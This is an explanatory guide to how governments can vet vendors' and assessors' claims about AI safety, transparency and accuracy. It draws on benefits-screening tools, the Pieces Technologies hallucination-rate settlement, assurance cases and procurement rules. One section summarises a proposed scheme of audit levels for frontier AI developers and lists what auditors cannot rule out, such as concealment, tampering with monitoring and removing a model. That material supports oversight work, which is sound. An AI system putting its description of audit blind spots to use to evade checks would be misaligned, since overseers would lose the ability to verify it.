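# How governments can vet outside organizations' claims about AI safety and transparency

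## What governments are offered and what vetting must establish

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer telephone calls, summarize medical records, match faces at airports and look for errors in benefit payments. They often buy these systems from companies instead of building them. Sellers usually claim that their product is accurate, safe or fair, or that staff can understand its results. Other organizations offer ways to check these claims, such as explanation software, audit checklists and certificates, and make their own claims about what these checks prove.

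A claim is a statement by an outside organization that a system or tool has some property. The organization making the claim, or claimant, may be a vendor, a consultancy, a research institute or a campaign group. Vetting is the work a public body does to find out whether a claim is sound enough to act on.

### A benefits-screening system

American food aid is a typical case. About 36 million people receive benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). States run the program, and the federal government has until now paid for the benefits in full. Under a 2025 law, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits. Blake's Newsweek article, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, puts the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%. That rate includes both underpayments and overpayments, and most of the errors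 are unintentional.

The data and AI company SAS sells a product for states in this position. Nevada has spent about $1 million on it, and West Virginia has bought it for nearly $900,000. Every month the software gives each of Nevada's benefit decisions a risk score, so caseworkers can start with the cases where an error looks most likely or most expensive. Michigan runs a different tool, MiCARA, which checks cases before approval. Officials in all three states say a caseworker still makes the decision.

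### What the words mean

Sellers use several terms almost interchangeably, and a screening system like Nevada's helps to separate them.

Transparency concerns disclosure. A state can be transparent about its screening system, even if nobody understands the underlying model, by telling people that the system exists, what data goes into it, who built it and how often it is wrong.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its output. If a risk score were the sum of five weighted facts about a household, a caseworker could work it out on paper, and specialists would call the model "glass-box". SAS lists regression, a weighted sum of this sort, among the techniques in its social-benefits software. A regression with several hundred inputs is much harder to follow than one with a handful, so a government can learn little about a model's interpretability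 from the name of its technique.

Explainability means being able to say why the model produced a particular output, for example that it flagged a case because the reported income did not match wage records. When people cannot read the model directly, separate software has to compute an explanation afterward. This post-hoc explanation may or may not describe what the model did. Some writers treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms, and marketing copy uses the terms even more loosely. Carahsoft's *AI-Powered Risk Intelligence Tools for Modern Government Oversight*, a reseller's page for a fraud-screening platform named TrackLight, contrasts the product with "black-box systems" on the grounds that every risk score comes with source documents and an audit trail. Those would let an investigator check the facts behind a score, but would not necessarily show how the model weighed them.

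Safety means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm in use. For benefits screening, the obvious harms are delaying or stopping food aid to people entitled to it, exposing their personal data, and singling out one group for extra scrutiny. A company selling a chatbot may use "safe" to mean something else, such as that the model refuses to help with dangerous requests. A claim that a system is safe is therefore of little use unless the claimant specifies which harms it covers and who is protected from them.

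An evaluation measures how a system performs, for example by running it on a thousand old cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. It may include an evaluation, but an auditor might also look at staff training, or at whether caseworkers ever overrule the system's score. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, uses "assurance" as the umbrella term for all the ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. A third party, meaning an assessor that is neither the maker nor the buyer, can do any of this work.

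A certificate is a body's written statement that a product, process, person or organization meets a standard. Accreditation confirms that a body that issues certificates, or carries out tests or inspections, is competent and impartial. In the UK, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants accreditation.

### Four kinds of offer

The most common offer is an AI product and a claim about it. SAS tells states that its food-aid software delivers results that are "easy to understand and explain" and that users will meet "the highest standards of trustworthy AI". These are claims about explainability and, loosely, about safety. SAS's announcements do not give the share of flagged cases that turn out to contain no error, which is probably the number a benefits agency most needs.

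Explanation tools are meant to show why an AI system gave the answer it did. For benefits screening, such a tool might list the facts that raised a household's score. A similar product, reView from the company Data Squared, reaches US agencies through a reseller, though it also produces the answers it traces. According to IT Brief Australia, it lets users trace each AI-generated answer back to the data it came from, and the company puts its accuracy at 99%, against 60% to 80% for ordinary systems that look up documents before answering. A buyer could confirm that the links to the data work and still not know whether the 99% figure is correct.

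Audit frameworks and checklists are often free. Nayyar (2026), in *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, presents one that a UNESCO network of civil society and academic groups developed between September 2025 and April 2026. *AI in Public Sector*, a summary on the website of the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, describes it as a practical template for government officials and civil society organizations. Such a framework tests nothing until someone fills it in, and offering one implies that whoever does so will have covered the things that matter.

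An audit or certificate gives the buyer a conclusion. For example, the British Standards Institution (BSI) sells an Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service. According to DSIT, BSI examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets and offers independent verification that the system performs as intended. How useful this verification is to a benefits agency depends on whose intentions BSI tested against and whether the test data resembled the agency's caseload.

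In practice, the four overlap. A vendor can put a certificate in its bid, bundle an explanation tool with the product, and cite a published framework as the standard for judging it. The agency then has four claims to check when it expected one.

### Who makes the offers, and how they arrive

The best available count of AI assurance suppliers comes from the UK, where DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimates that 524 firms sell AI assurance. Only 84 of them specialize in it. Another 225, more than four in ten, are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are companies that adopted AI and built up assurance in-house. The estimate excludes organizations that do not sell commercial services, so universities, research institutes and charities would add to the total.

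These firms added about £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024. DSIT's 2025 roadmap projects that this will pass £18.8 billion by 2035, but only if barriers to the wider adoption of AI are reduced. A year earlier, the department had projected £6.53 billion by 2035, assuming that many barriers would remain and growth would continue at the pace of the previous five years. The higher figure would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, and the lower one between 18% and 19%. DSIT says it wants this industry to grow, so it seems wise to read £18.8 billion as an ambition.

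The market for the AI systems themselves is growing too. The latest US federal count, reported in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), is 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 in 2024. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting. Agencies rated 445 of the uses as "high-impact", and about half, 1,818, had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar growth a year earlier in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. Some of the increase may reflect fuller reporting.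 There is no comparable count for US states, but analysts found more than 1,000 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use*.

Offers reach officials by several routes. In the standard process, an agency publishes its requirements and vendors respond with tenders. Vendors also make unsolicited offers. One SAS specialist spent three months traveling to dozens of states to talk about their coming budget shortfalls and the product that might reduce them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a maintenance-tracking package that arrived with a chatbot nobody had requested. An agency can also acquire AI by renewing a contract for older software to which the vendor has since added AI features. Some vendors offer a free pilot, and by the time it ends, the agency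 has loaded its data and trained its staff.

Frameworks tend to be published as standards or policy advice. BCG, a consultancy that sells services to governments, sets out in *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026) what effective AI assurance should do for them. Such a document can influence what officials later ask for even if they buy nothing.

The route matters for vetting because it affects who sets the questions. In a tender, the agency can specify what it wants to know. In most of the other cases, the claimant has chosen what to measure before the agency gets involved.

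### Why the buyer is at a disadvantage

A vendor that makes claims about its system holds the evidence for them, including the training data, the code and the results of its own tests, even those that went badly. The agency sees what the vendor chooses to show, and the public may see less. *Public Benefits, Private Vendors*, by the US privacy research group EPIC, describes how requests for information about vendor-run benefits systems were met with the reply that the information was "proprietary and confidential", a category that US open-records laws protect. This affects many people because most state Medicaid agencies use private companies' software to determine who qualifies for public health insurance, according to Blodnieks's *Medicaid Eligibility System Vendor Map*. Agencies also often lack specialists who could scrutinize a vendor's evidence if they had it. Officials at all five agencies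 that GAO selected raised this problem.

A screening system's quality is hard to judge even after the agency has used it, which makes it close to what economists call a credence good. Caseworkers open the cases it flags and find errors in some of them, so the system appears to work. Unless the agency also opens a random sample of cases, it does not learn what the system missed or whether random selection would have found nearly as many errors.

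From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, that turned 315 facts about each welfare recipient into a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, reports that the city's internal evaluation found it only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. If random checks turned up fraud in 10 of every 100 cases, a model that good would find 15, and the other 85 people would be investigated for nothing. In the journalists' tests, the model also gave higher scores to women and to people who spoke poor Dutch. The journalists could not establish whether those groups committed more fraud, because the city withheld the outcome data on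 privacy grounds. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used its code for checking whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, although it said that similar internal assessments led it to suspend the model. Getting the materials took the journalists nearly two years, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave this much access.

Buying assurance may not solve the problem, because assurance has the same defect. DSIT calls the quality of assurance on the UK market "currently unclear" and cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could lead to harm. Auditors told the department that they also struggle to get information from the firms they examine. The UK's response so far is to build an assurance profession through a consortium. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026)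 reports the consortium's launch.

False claims about a system mostly harm people other than its seller and buyer. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of residents of unemployment fraud. Blake reports that a state review of 22,000 of its fraud findings judged 93% of them wrong. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they could not repay what MiDAS said they owed, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), and a $20 million settlement came only in 2024. The comparison with Michigan's new food-aid tool is limited, because MiDAS sent accusations automatically while the new tool leaves the decision to a specialist. But the incentives should still worry anyone vetting such a tool, because the main SNAP error rate does not count eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away. A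 state could use screening software to lower its error rate and avoid the federal penalty even if some eligible families went without food aid.

### The questions vetting must answer

1. What exactly is the claim? Michigan's health department told state senators that its AI tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan Public ties the $150,000 to about 1,500 case reads, Blake to all 17,500. On one reading the tool found $100 per case, on the other less than $9, and "potential" leaves open how many of the errors were real.

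2. Is it true? SAS reports that Nevada caseworkers using its scores identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. That is evidence of something. To judge it, an official would also need to know how many cases the workers opened, how many of those were in order, and what the same workers would have found without the scores.

3. Is it true here? Nevada's error rate was well below the national average before it bought the software, and a result from there may not carry over to a state with other forms, other languages and a messier caseload. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan, a civil rights group, has asked that state whether its tool makes more mistakes on complicated applications or those of second-language speakers. An overall accuracy figure cannot answer that.

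4. Who says so? The $130,000 comes from the company that sells the product. The assurance that Nevada has not wrongly denied or delayed anyone's benefits comes from the state, which chose the product and faced a possible $52 million penalty without some improvement. Either statement may be correct, but neither comes from a third party.

5. Will it stay true? Models can lose accuracy as the population or the rules change. Vendors also alter their products. SAS expects its model to become more precise as it takes in more monthly data, and if so, the system that Nevada relies on next year will differ from the one that produced the first two months of results.

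## Turning a claim into something that can be tested

A claim is testable when the vendor and the agency can agree in advance on a result that would show it is false. "Our tool makes the model fully transparent" fails this standard because it is hard to think of a result that would contradict it. A precise-looking number can also fail, as did an error rate that a Texas company advertised to hospitals.

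### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Pieces, a Dallas company, sold software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Such software sometimes "hallucinates", or writes something false or misleading. In August 2023, the company announced that its software had written more than 1 million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 (Pieces Technologies, 2023). A bullet point at the top of the announcement gave the same figure, written as "<.001", without the word "severe". The company said it guaranteed its low rate by contract.

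The company later advertised a rate a hundred times lower. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the settlement cites a severe hallucination rate of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical" rate of less than 0.001%. These figures are also equal, so it is unclear whether "critical" and "severe" were different categories. The company had by then reported 5.4 million summaries. For that many summaries, the 2023 rate would allow up to 5,400 severe errors, and the later rate up to 54.

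A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces picked summaries at random and had a second AI system check them against the medical records. That system flagged any summary that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician then reviewed the flagged ones. If the rate counted only the errors that physicians confirmed, it left out every severe error that the second system missed. If the system caught only half of the severe errors, the true rate would have been double the reported one.

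The Texas Attorney General announced the settlement in a press release on September 18, 2024. The release accuses Pieces of deceptive claims about accuracy and safety, but elsewhere calls the metrics only "likely inaccurate". It gives no error rate calculated by the state. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) quotes the agreement as alleging that the company's statements "may have violated" Texas consumer-protection law.

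Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates, did not mention product safety, and rested on a severity scale that the company had developed because the industry had none. The claim about safety is debatable, since the terms require Pieces to disclose risks such as physical injury from inaccurate outputs.

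The company had a point about severity. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) notes that a summary wrongly stating that a patient was vomiting could lead to bad care, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. But a severity scale only helps buyers who can see it, and a hallucination rate may miss most errors. Stanford University (2026) reports that feedback on 100 summaries from a different AI tool identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. A physician rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it left out a completed course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk.

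Pieces paid no penalty. The agreement runs for five years, with a possible early end after one, and requires the company to disclose:

- what any accuracy metric in its marketing means and how the company calculated it, unless an outside auditor substantiates the figure
- what data and models it used to train its products
- what the products are for, and what training users need
- known or reasonably knowable risks, limitations and misuses
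- whatever else users need to understand an output, watch for patterns of inaccuracy and avoid misuse
- any financial arrangements with people who endorse the products

Singer and colleagues suggest that buyers of other AI tools use these terms as vetting questions. That seems sensible, and an agency can ask these questions before signing, when the vendor has the most reason to answer.

Texas has since sued OpenAI under its deceptive-trade laws for marketing ChatGPT as safe (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). "Safe" is a much vaguer claim than "<1 per 100,000", so it gives a court less to measure, whatever the merits of the case.

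### The parts of a complete claim

Suppose a vendor offers a state benefits agency an add-on for its screening model and says it "makes the model fully transparent". The agency should first ask what a caseworker will be able to see. If the vendor answers that caseworkers will see why the model flagged a household, the claim has narrowed to explainability. It does not cover telling applicants that the model exists or publishing how often it is wrong.

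The agency can then fill in eight parts. In this example, the right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the new claim. The figures are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2 of the tool, attached to the risk model in service since March 1, |
| Task | lists the three facts that did most to raise a household's risk score |
| Population | in every food-aid case that the model flags, whatever the applicant's language. |
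| Measure and denominator | A list is correct if resetting any listed fact to a typical value lowers the score more than resetting any unlisted fact. The success rate is correct lists divided by flagged cases. |
| Threshold | The rate is at least 95% overall and at least 90% for applications not in English, |
| Conditions of use | in live use, with records as incomplete as they usually are. |
| Evidence | The agency will check 400 flagged cases drawn at random, and 100 more that are not in English. |
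| Refuting finding | The vendor accepts that more than 20 wrong lists among the 400, or more than 10 among the 100, refute the claim. |

A testable claim has to specify the system's configuration as well as its product name. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a guide from an AI evaluation research program, notes that a reseller may add filters, an integrator may add components, and the agency may add its own documents and rules. Any of these can alter the results, so the guide recommends keeping a dated record of the exact configuration and defining which changes would require a new test. Changes of ownership can matter too. Smarter Technologies has bought Pieces and used its technology in a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. A hospital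 considering that product would need a new error rate for it.

The denominator is the easiest part to overlook. If a state handles 100,000 cases in a month, the model flags 5,000 of them, and the tool gives wrong reasons for 500 of those, the tool is wrong in 10% of flagged cases but only 0.5% of all cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. The 2023 Pieces announcement gave its rate of severe errors per summary alongside studies that found serious errors in up to 10% of patients' medical records, although a record may be far longer than a summary.

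The measure in the table is one of several for faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The agency should choose the threshold itself, before it sees any results, based on the harm a wrong answer could cause. Here, a caseworker who investigates the wrong fact could delay a family's food aid.

Vendors will probably resist the refuting finding most, sometimes with good reason. A tool that was right exactly 95% of the time would still fail the 400-case check more than 40% of the time by chance, so the two sides might agree on a margin. Very low error rates are also hard to verify, since supporting a claim of less than 1 error in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checked cases with no errors. But if a vendor won't accept any finding as refuting its claim, the claim can't be tested.

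The rewritten claim covers much less than "fully transparent" seemed to. The tool could pass the test even if its risk scores were poor or unfair. A vendor that wants credit for more can make further claims, each with its own test.

### Assurance cases

An agency usually wants to know something broader than any one test result, such as whether caseworkers can rely on the tool's reasons. An assurance case sets out why particular evidence should justify a broader conclusion like this. The idea comes from safety engineering, where the usual form is the safety case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that justify a system's safety. An assurance case has the same structure but can concern any property.

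It has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and an argument connecting them. A good one also records doubts that could defeat the argument, which specialists call defeaters. A small case for the screening tool, again with invented results, might look like this:

- Claim: caseworkers can rely on the tool's reasons when deciding what to check in a flagged case.
  - Argument: they can do so if the reasons match what raised the score and if caseworkers understand them.
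    - Evidence that the reasons match: 388 of 400 lists were correct, as were 93 of the 100 for applications not in English.
      - Doubt: the vendor may have changed the model since the test. The agency's configuration record shows no change, which answers this.
    - Evidence that caseworkers understand them: 30 caseworkers read ten lists each and chose the right record to check 270 times out of 300.
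      - Doubt: they had more time than on a normal working day. Nobody has answered this yet.
  - Doubt about the argument itself: a list can match the score and still mislead, if the model relies on a fact that has little to do with payment errors. Nobody has answered this either.

The last doubt would remain even if every test result were perfect, because it is about whether the evidence supports the claim. The agency could respond by gathering more evidence, narrowing the claim or restricting how caseworkers use the tool. For the Pieces error rate, the obvious doubt was whether the flagging system missed severe errors. Physicians could have checked by reading a random sample of the summaries the system had not flagged.

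The party seeking approval often writes the assurance case, and it has little reason to list the most damaging doubts. Reviewers should add their own doubts before reading the vendor's answers.

### Four levels of assurance

A company may have left out bad results, or given the assessor a system that behaves better than the one its customers use. How far an auditor can rule this out depends on its access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this in audits of companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. A maker of benefits-screening software would normally fall outside that group, but the levels are still a useful guide to how strong a claim an assessment can support.

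| Level | Access | What an auditor can conclude | What the auditor cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of querying several versions of a system from outside, with the option to turn off its safety filters. Some internal documents and staff interviews. | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system. | Gaps between documents and actual practice, or any deliberate concealment. |
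| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with a partial view inside key systems. Test logs, safety cases, decision records and interviews across departments. | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its procedures in the areas sampled. | Problems outside the sample, hidden systems or sophisticated fraud. |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to all models, training data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring. | The company as a whole is very likely doing what it says. | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties. |
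| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams. | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat. | Wholly new methods of evasion, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. |

The levels also differ in how well they protect against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part is mistaken for a finding about the whole. For example, an auditor might examine a company's flagship model but never see a riskier version the company built for one customer. AAL-1 offers little protection against such errors.

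According to the paper, AAL-3 was very difficult at best in January 2026 and AAL-4 was infeasible, for three reasons. First, an auditor would have to establish that nothing important is missing, yet someone can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model out of a data center on a USB stick. Second, the information auditors need is often mixed up with trade secrets or security-sensitive details. Cryptography can in principle prove a fact about a system without revealing anything else, but it still takes too much computing power at this scale, and pilots of mutually confidential testing have used only small models that were not in commercial service. Third, auditors would need to keep monitoring the system, because a finding can become outdated as soon as the system changes. In the paper's estimate, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant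 investment began soon.

Even the lower levels are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. At that price, an AAL-2 audit would at least double Nevada's spending on its screening software. Audits of narrower systems may well cost less, but states would still have good reason to share them.

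Most of what vendors offer falls below AAL-1. A slide deck doesn't qualify for any level because it contains claims but no tests. A vendor's benchmark score for its own product is evidence, but no third party has checked it. TAIRC advises agencies not to accept a screenshot of such a score without the versions of the benchmark and model, the test conditions, the scoring method and the score's relevance to the agency's task. An independent assessor's black-box test, in which the assessor submits inputs and sees only the outputs, can form part of an AAL-1 audit, but only if the assessor also gets the other access listed in the table.

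A benefits agency might still learn more from a black-box test on its own past cases than from an AAL-2 audit of the vendor. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about the company's systems and practices, while the agency usually most needs to know how one product handles its caseload. As TAIRC notes, an independent tester can still use unrepresentative data or choose the wrong metric.

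## Checks before a contract is signed

An agency should do most of its checking before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. The checks work best in a fixed order because later checks depend on what earlier ones produce.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the need | The problem, whom it affects and how well the agency handles it now | A short statement of need, with a baseline figure and the result that would justify buying |
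| 2. Research the market | The statement of need and other agencies' experience | Possible suppliers and prices, including options without AI |
| 3. Screen the organization | Ownership records, accounts, names of key staff, a client list, court and regulators' records | A decision to continue or stop, and questions for the vendor |
| 4. Request documents | One list of requests, the same for every bidder | A file on each bidder, with the gaps marked |
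| 5. Call references | The full client list, including clients who left | Notes on what happened after installation |
| 6. Require a demonstration | Agency cases with known answers that the vendor has never seen | Error counts for each product and for the agency's present method |
| 7. Score the evidence | Criteria and weights that the agency fixed before bids arrived | A ranking, with reasons |
| 8. Record the decision | Everything above | A file that another agency could learn from, including open doubts |

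### How the steps fail

An agency that hears a vendor's pitch before defining its own need tends to describe that need in the vendor's terms. It might ask for "AI risk scoring" when its real problem is a confusing application form. Failing to define the need at all can also cause problems. The Defense Department funded Maven, which searches imagery for potential targets, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

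Market research is of little use if the agency talks only to vendors that approached it. The research should also cover the price at full scale, which may not be clear from a pilot. The Army turned down a proposal for targeting software that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in license fees for the whole fleet.

Screening often stops at the company that signs the contract. A reseller can be financially sound but know very little about the model it sells, so the agency needs to check the developer too. Company names also change, so a hospital that searches for lawsuits against Smarter Technologies could miss the Texas settlement with Pieces, a firm that Smarter Technologies bought. For a research institute or campaign group, the agency should ask who funds it and whether the people named in the offer have done this kind of assessment before.

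Written bids are weaker evidence now that AI can write most of their text. The Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)*, an ideas paper with no legal force, cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies received 40% more proposals, nearly 90% of them non-compliant. The figures are second-hand, but the lab that produced the paper reports a similar pattern in its own projects. The paper suggests requiring vendors to disclose which AI tools they used and who checked the text. Agencies can also question bidders by phone or ask for a live demonstration, which is probably more reliable than a disclosure form.

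A vendor that chooses its own references will choose satisfied clients. The agency should pick references from the vendor's full client list and ask them for numbers. For example, a state considering SAS's screening software could ask Nevada how many flagged cases turned out to contain no error.

Demonstrations are unreliable when the vendor picks the cases. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to find disaster damage in aerial images. Officials noticed that it did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. A trial on images from several regions might have revealed both problems before FEMA paid for the system.

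Reviewers can score a proposal wrongly if they misunderstand a single term. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, a guide for procurement teams, warns that non-experts confuse accuracy with precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 benefit cases contain an error, and a tool flags 100 cases, 50 of which contain one. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that contain an error, is 50%. Its recall, the share of errors that it catches, is also 50%. Its accuracy is 90% because it also correctly leaves 850 sound cases unflagged, but a tool that flagged nothing would be just as accurate.

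Agencies often skip the last step, which is to record what they learned from a purchase. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tried a tool called SoKat, which read veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. VA dropped it in January 2023 because the improvement over existing methods did not justify the cost. It did not record the lessons, although it had several other AI purchases under way for suicide prevention. FEMA also kept no record of its model's trouble with dwellings, and it renewed the vendor's contract for another year. GAO found that none of the four departments and agencies whose purchases it examined collected such lessons systematically. All four agreed to start doing so.

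### When the vendor makes the first move

This sequence assumes the agency starts the purchase, but often the vendor does. GAO compared the two approaches in its review of 13 federal AI acquisitions. An agency that starts the process itself can set terms to fit its needs, but it may wait a long time. VA leaders said an ordinary contract can take two years to award. When a vendor proposes the purchase, the agency gets new technology sooner but may have no contract terms about AI. That raises the risk of unexpected costs and of the model becoming less reliable with no one obliged to fix it. GAO considers it too soon to tell which approach works better. Its 13 cases can't answer that question because it chose them for variety.

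Buying quickly can also limit what an agency can ask for later. To meet deadlines for a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, FEMA used an existing contract. Under that contract, it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

Nari Johnson, Elise Silva and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities for *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) and found that cities often acquired AI outside the conventional procurement process. A city that vets AI only during formal tenders will miss many of these systems.

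An agency doesn't have to answer an unsolicited proposal on the vendor's schedule. It can log the offer, go back to the first step and ask whether the problem would have been a priority without the pitch. If not, it can decline. Otherwise, it should write its own statement of need and invite other suppliers to respond, but it must not share the first vendor's confidential details with them.

### Free offers

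An offer of free technology is an unsolicited proposal that leaves the price until later. The best-documented case involves cybersecurity rather than AI. In 2021, after a series of cyberattacks, the White House asked technology companies for help, and Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave federal agencies its advanced security tools free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them.

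ProPublica interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who worked on the offer, most of whom spoke anonymously. Several described a plan to make the upgrades hard to remove before payment was due. The upgraded license cost nearly 60% more than the one many agencies already had. The Defense Department had resisted that price for years but began paying it when the trial ended. Salespeople also advised agencies to drop competitors' security products as redundant, which left agencies with fewer products to return to.

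Contracting lawyers told ProPublica that the deals sidestepped, and possibly broke, laws that limit gifts from contractors and require open competition. Microsoft replied that it was answering an urgent government request and that agencies were free to use other vendors. Both accounts could be true, since the agencies probably got better security but made a long-term purchase without comparing suppliers.

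In April 2026, ProPublica applied the lesson to AI. Under a program called OneGov, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, had arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, expected these low prices to weaken the government's bargaining position once staff had built their work around the tools. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in a paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

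The first renewals have been milder than that. OpenAI moved to charging by use, at half its normal rate until the end of 2028 and with no minimum spend (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic offers a 40% discount on use of Claude (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its deal twice, most recently to February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Still, a discount on metered use does not cap the bill, and agencies that had ChatGPT for a year for $1 will now be charged for however much their staff use it.

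An agency that wants to accept a free offer can protect itself by treating it as a purchase:

- Write the statement of need and the pass mark first, as for any other product.
- Get the price after the free period in writing, and check that the budget could cover it.
- Limit the number of users, the data they may enter and the length of the trial.
- Keep the present system running, and make sure the agency can take its data out in a usable format.
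- Set a decision date, and stop on that date unless someone makes the case for continuing.
- Ask a lawyer whether the agency may accept the gift. US federal agencies can take free services only under a written agreement that the donor will not be paid for them.

### Which rules require tests

Most of the rules on buying AI can be met with documents alone. The main exception is the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), usually called M-25-22. When federal agencies evaluate proposals, they "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" and should seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use. For independent evaluations under the contract, agencies must use their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. They may let the vendor run the tests only if they monitor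 the vendor closely and get results detailed enough to verify.

It is unclear how binding the duty to test is before a contract is awarded. GAO's summary of the memo says agencies are "encouraged" to test, and a busy agency could skip testing by saying it isn't "practicable".

A companion memo, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where an AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to essential services. These uses need an impact assessment and, according to GSA officials interviewed by GAO, extra testing. A federal benefits-screening tool might qualify, although a vendor could argue that the caseworker, not the tool's score, is the basis for the decision. Neither memo binds the states that run food aid.

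The third federal memo relies much more on paperwork. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, comes from the White House budget office and covers large language models, the kind behind chatbots. It requires these models to be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
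- a summary "card" describing the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

An agency may ask for more, such as the results of the vendor's own bias tests, but the memo does not require the agency to run any tests itself.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves. The memo sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, and Hickok notes that the one for xAI's Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Users' complaints can also go straight to the vendor, which decides whether to act. Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had pressed for stronger federal rules.

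The gap is somewhat narrower than Hickok suggests. M-26-04 adds to M-25-22 without replacing it, so agencies buying language models should still test them where practicable. Hickok's criticism is better supported for existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable". The first OneGov deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google date from August 2025, before either memo applied to new purchases. Both memos should apply to orders under this year's renewals.

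Agencies can go further than the memos. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's letter *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* instructed its contracting officers to include minimum accuracy thresholds and a plan for bias testing in AI purchases. Someone must complete an impact assessment before the department invites bids or, for simpler purchases, before it awards the contract. The system must pass validation tests for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before it goes into use, so these tests can come after the contract is signed, when withdrawing costs more. The letter does not cover the management contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

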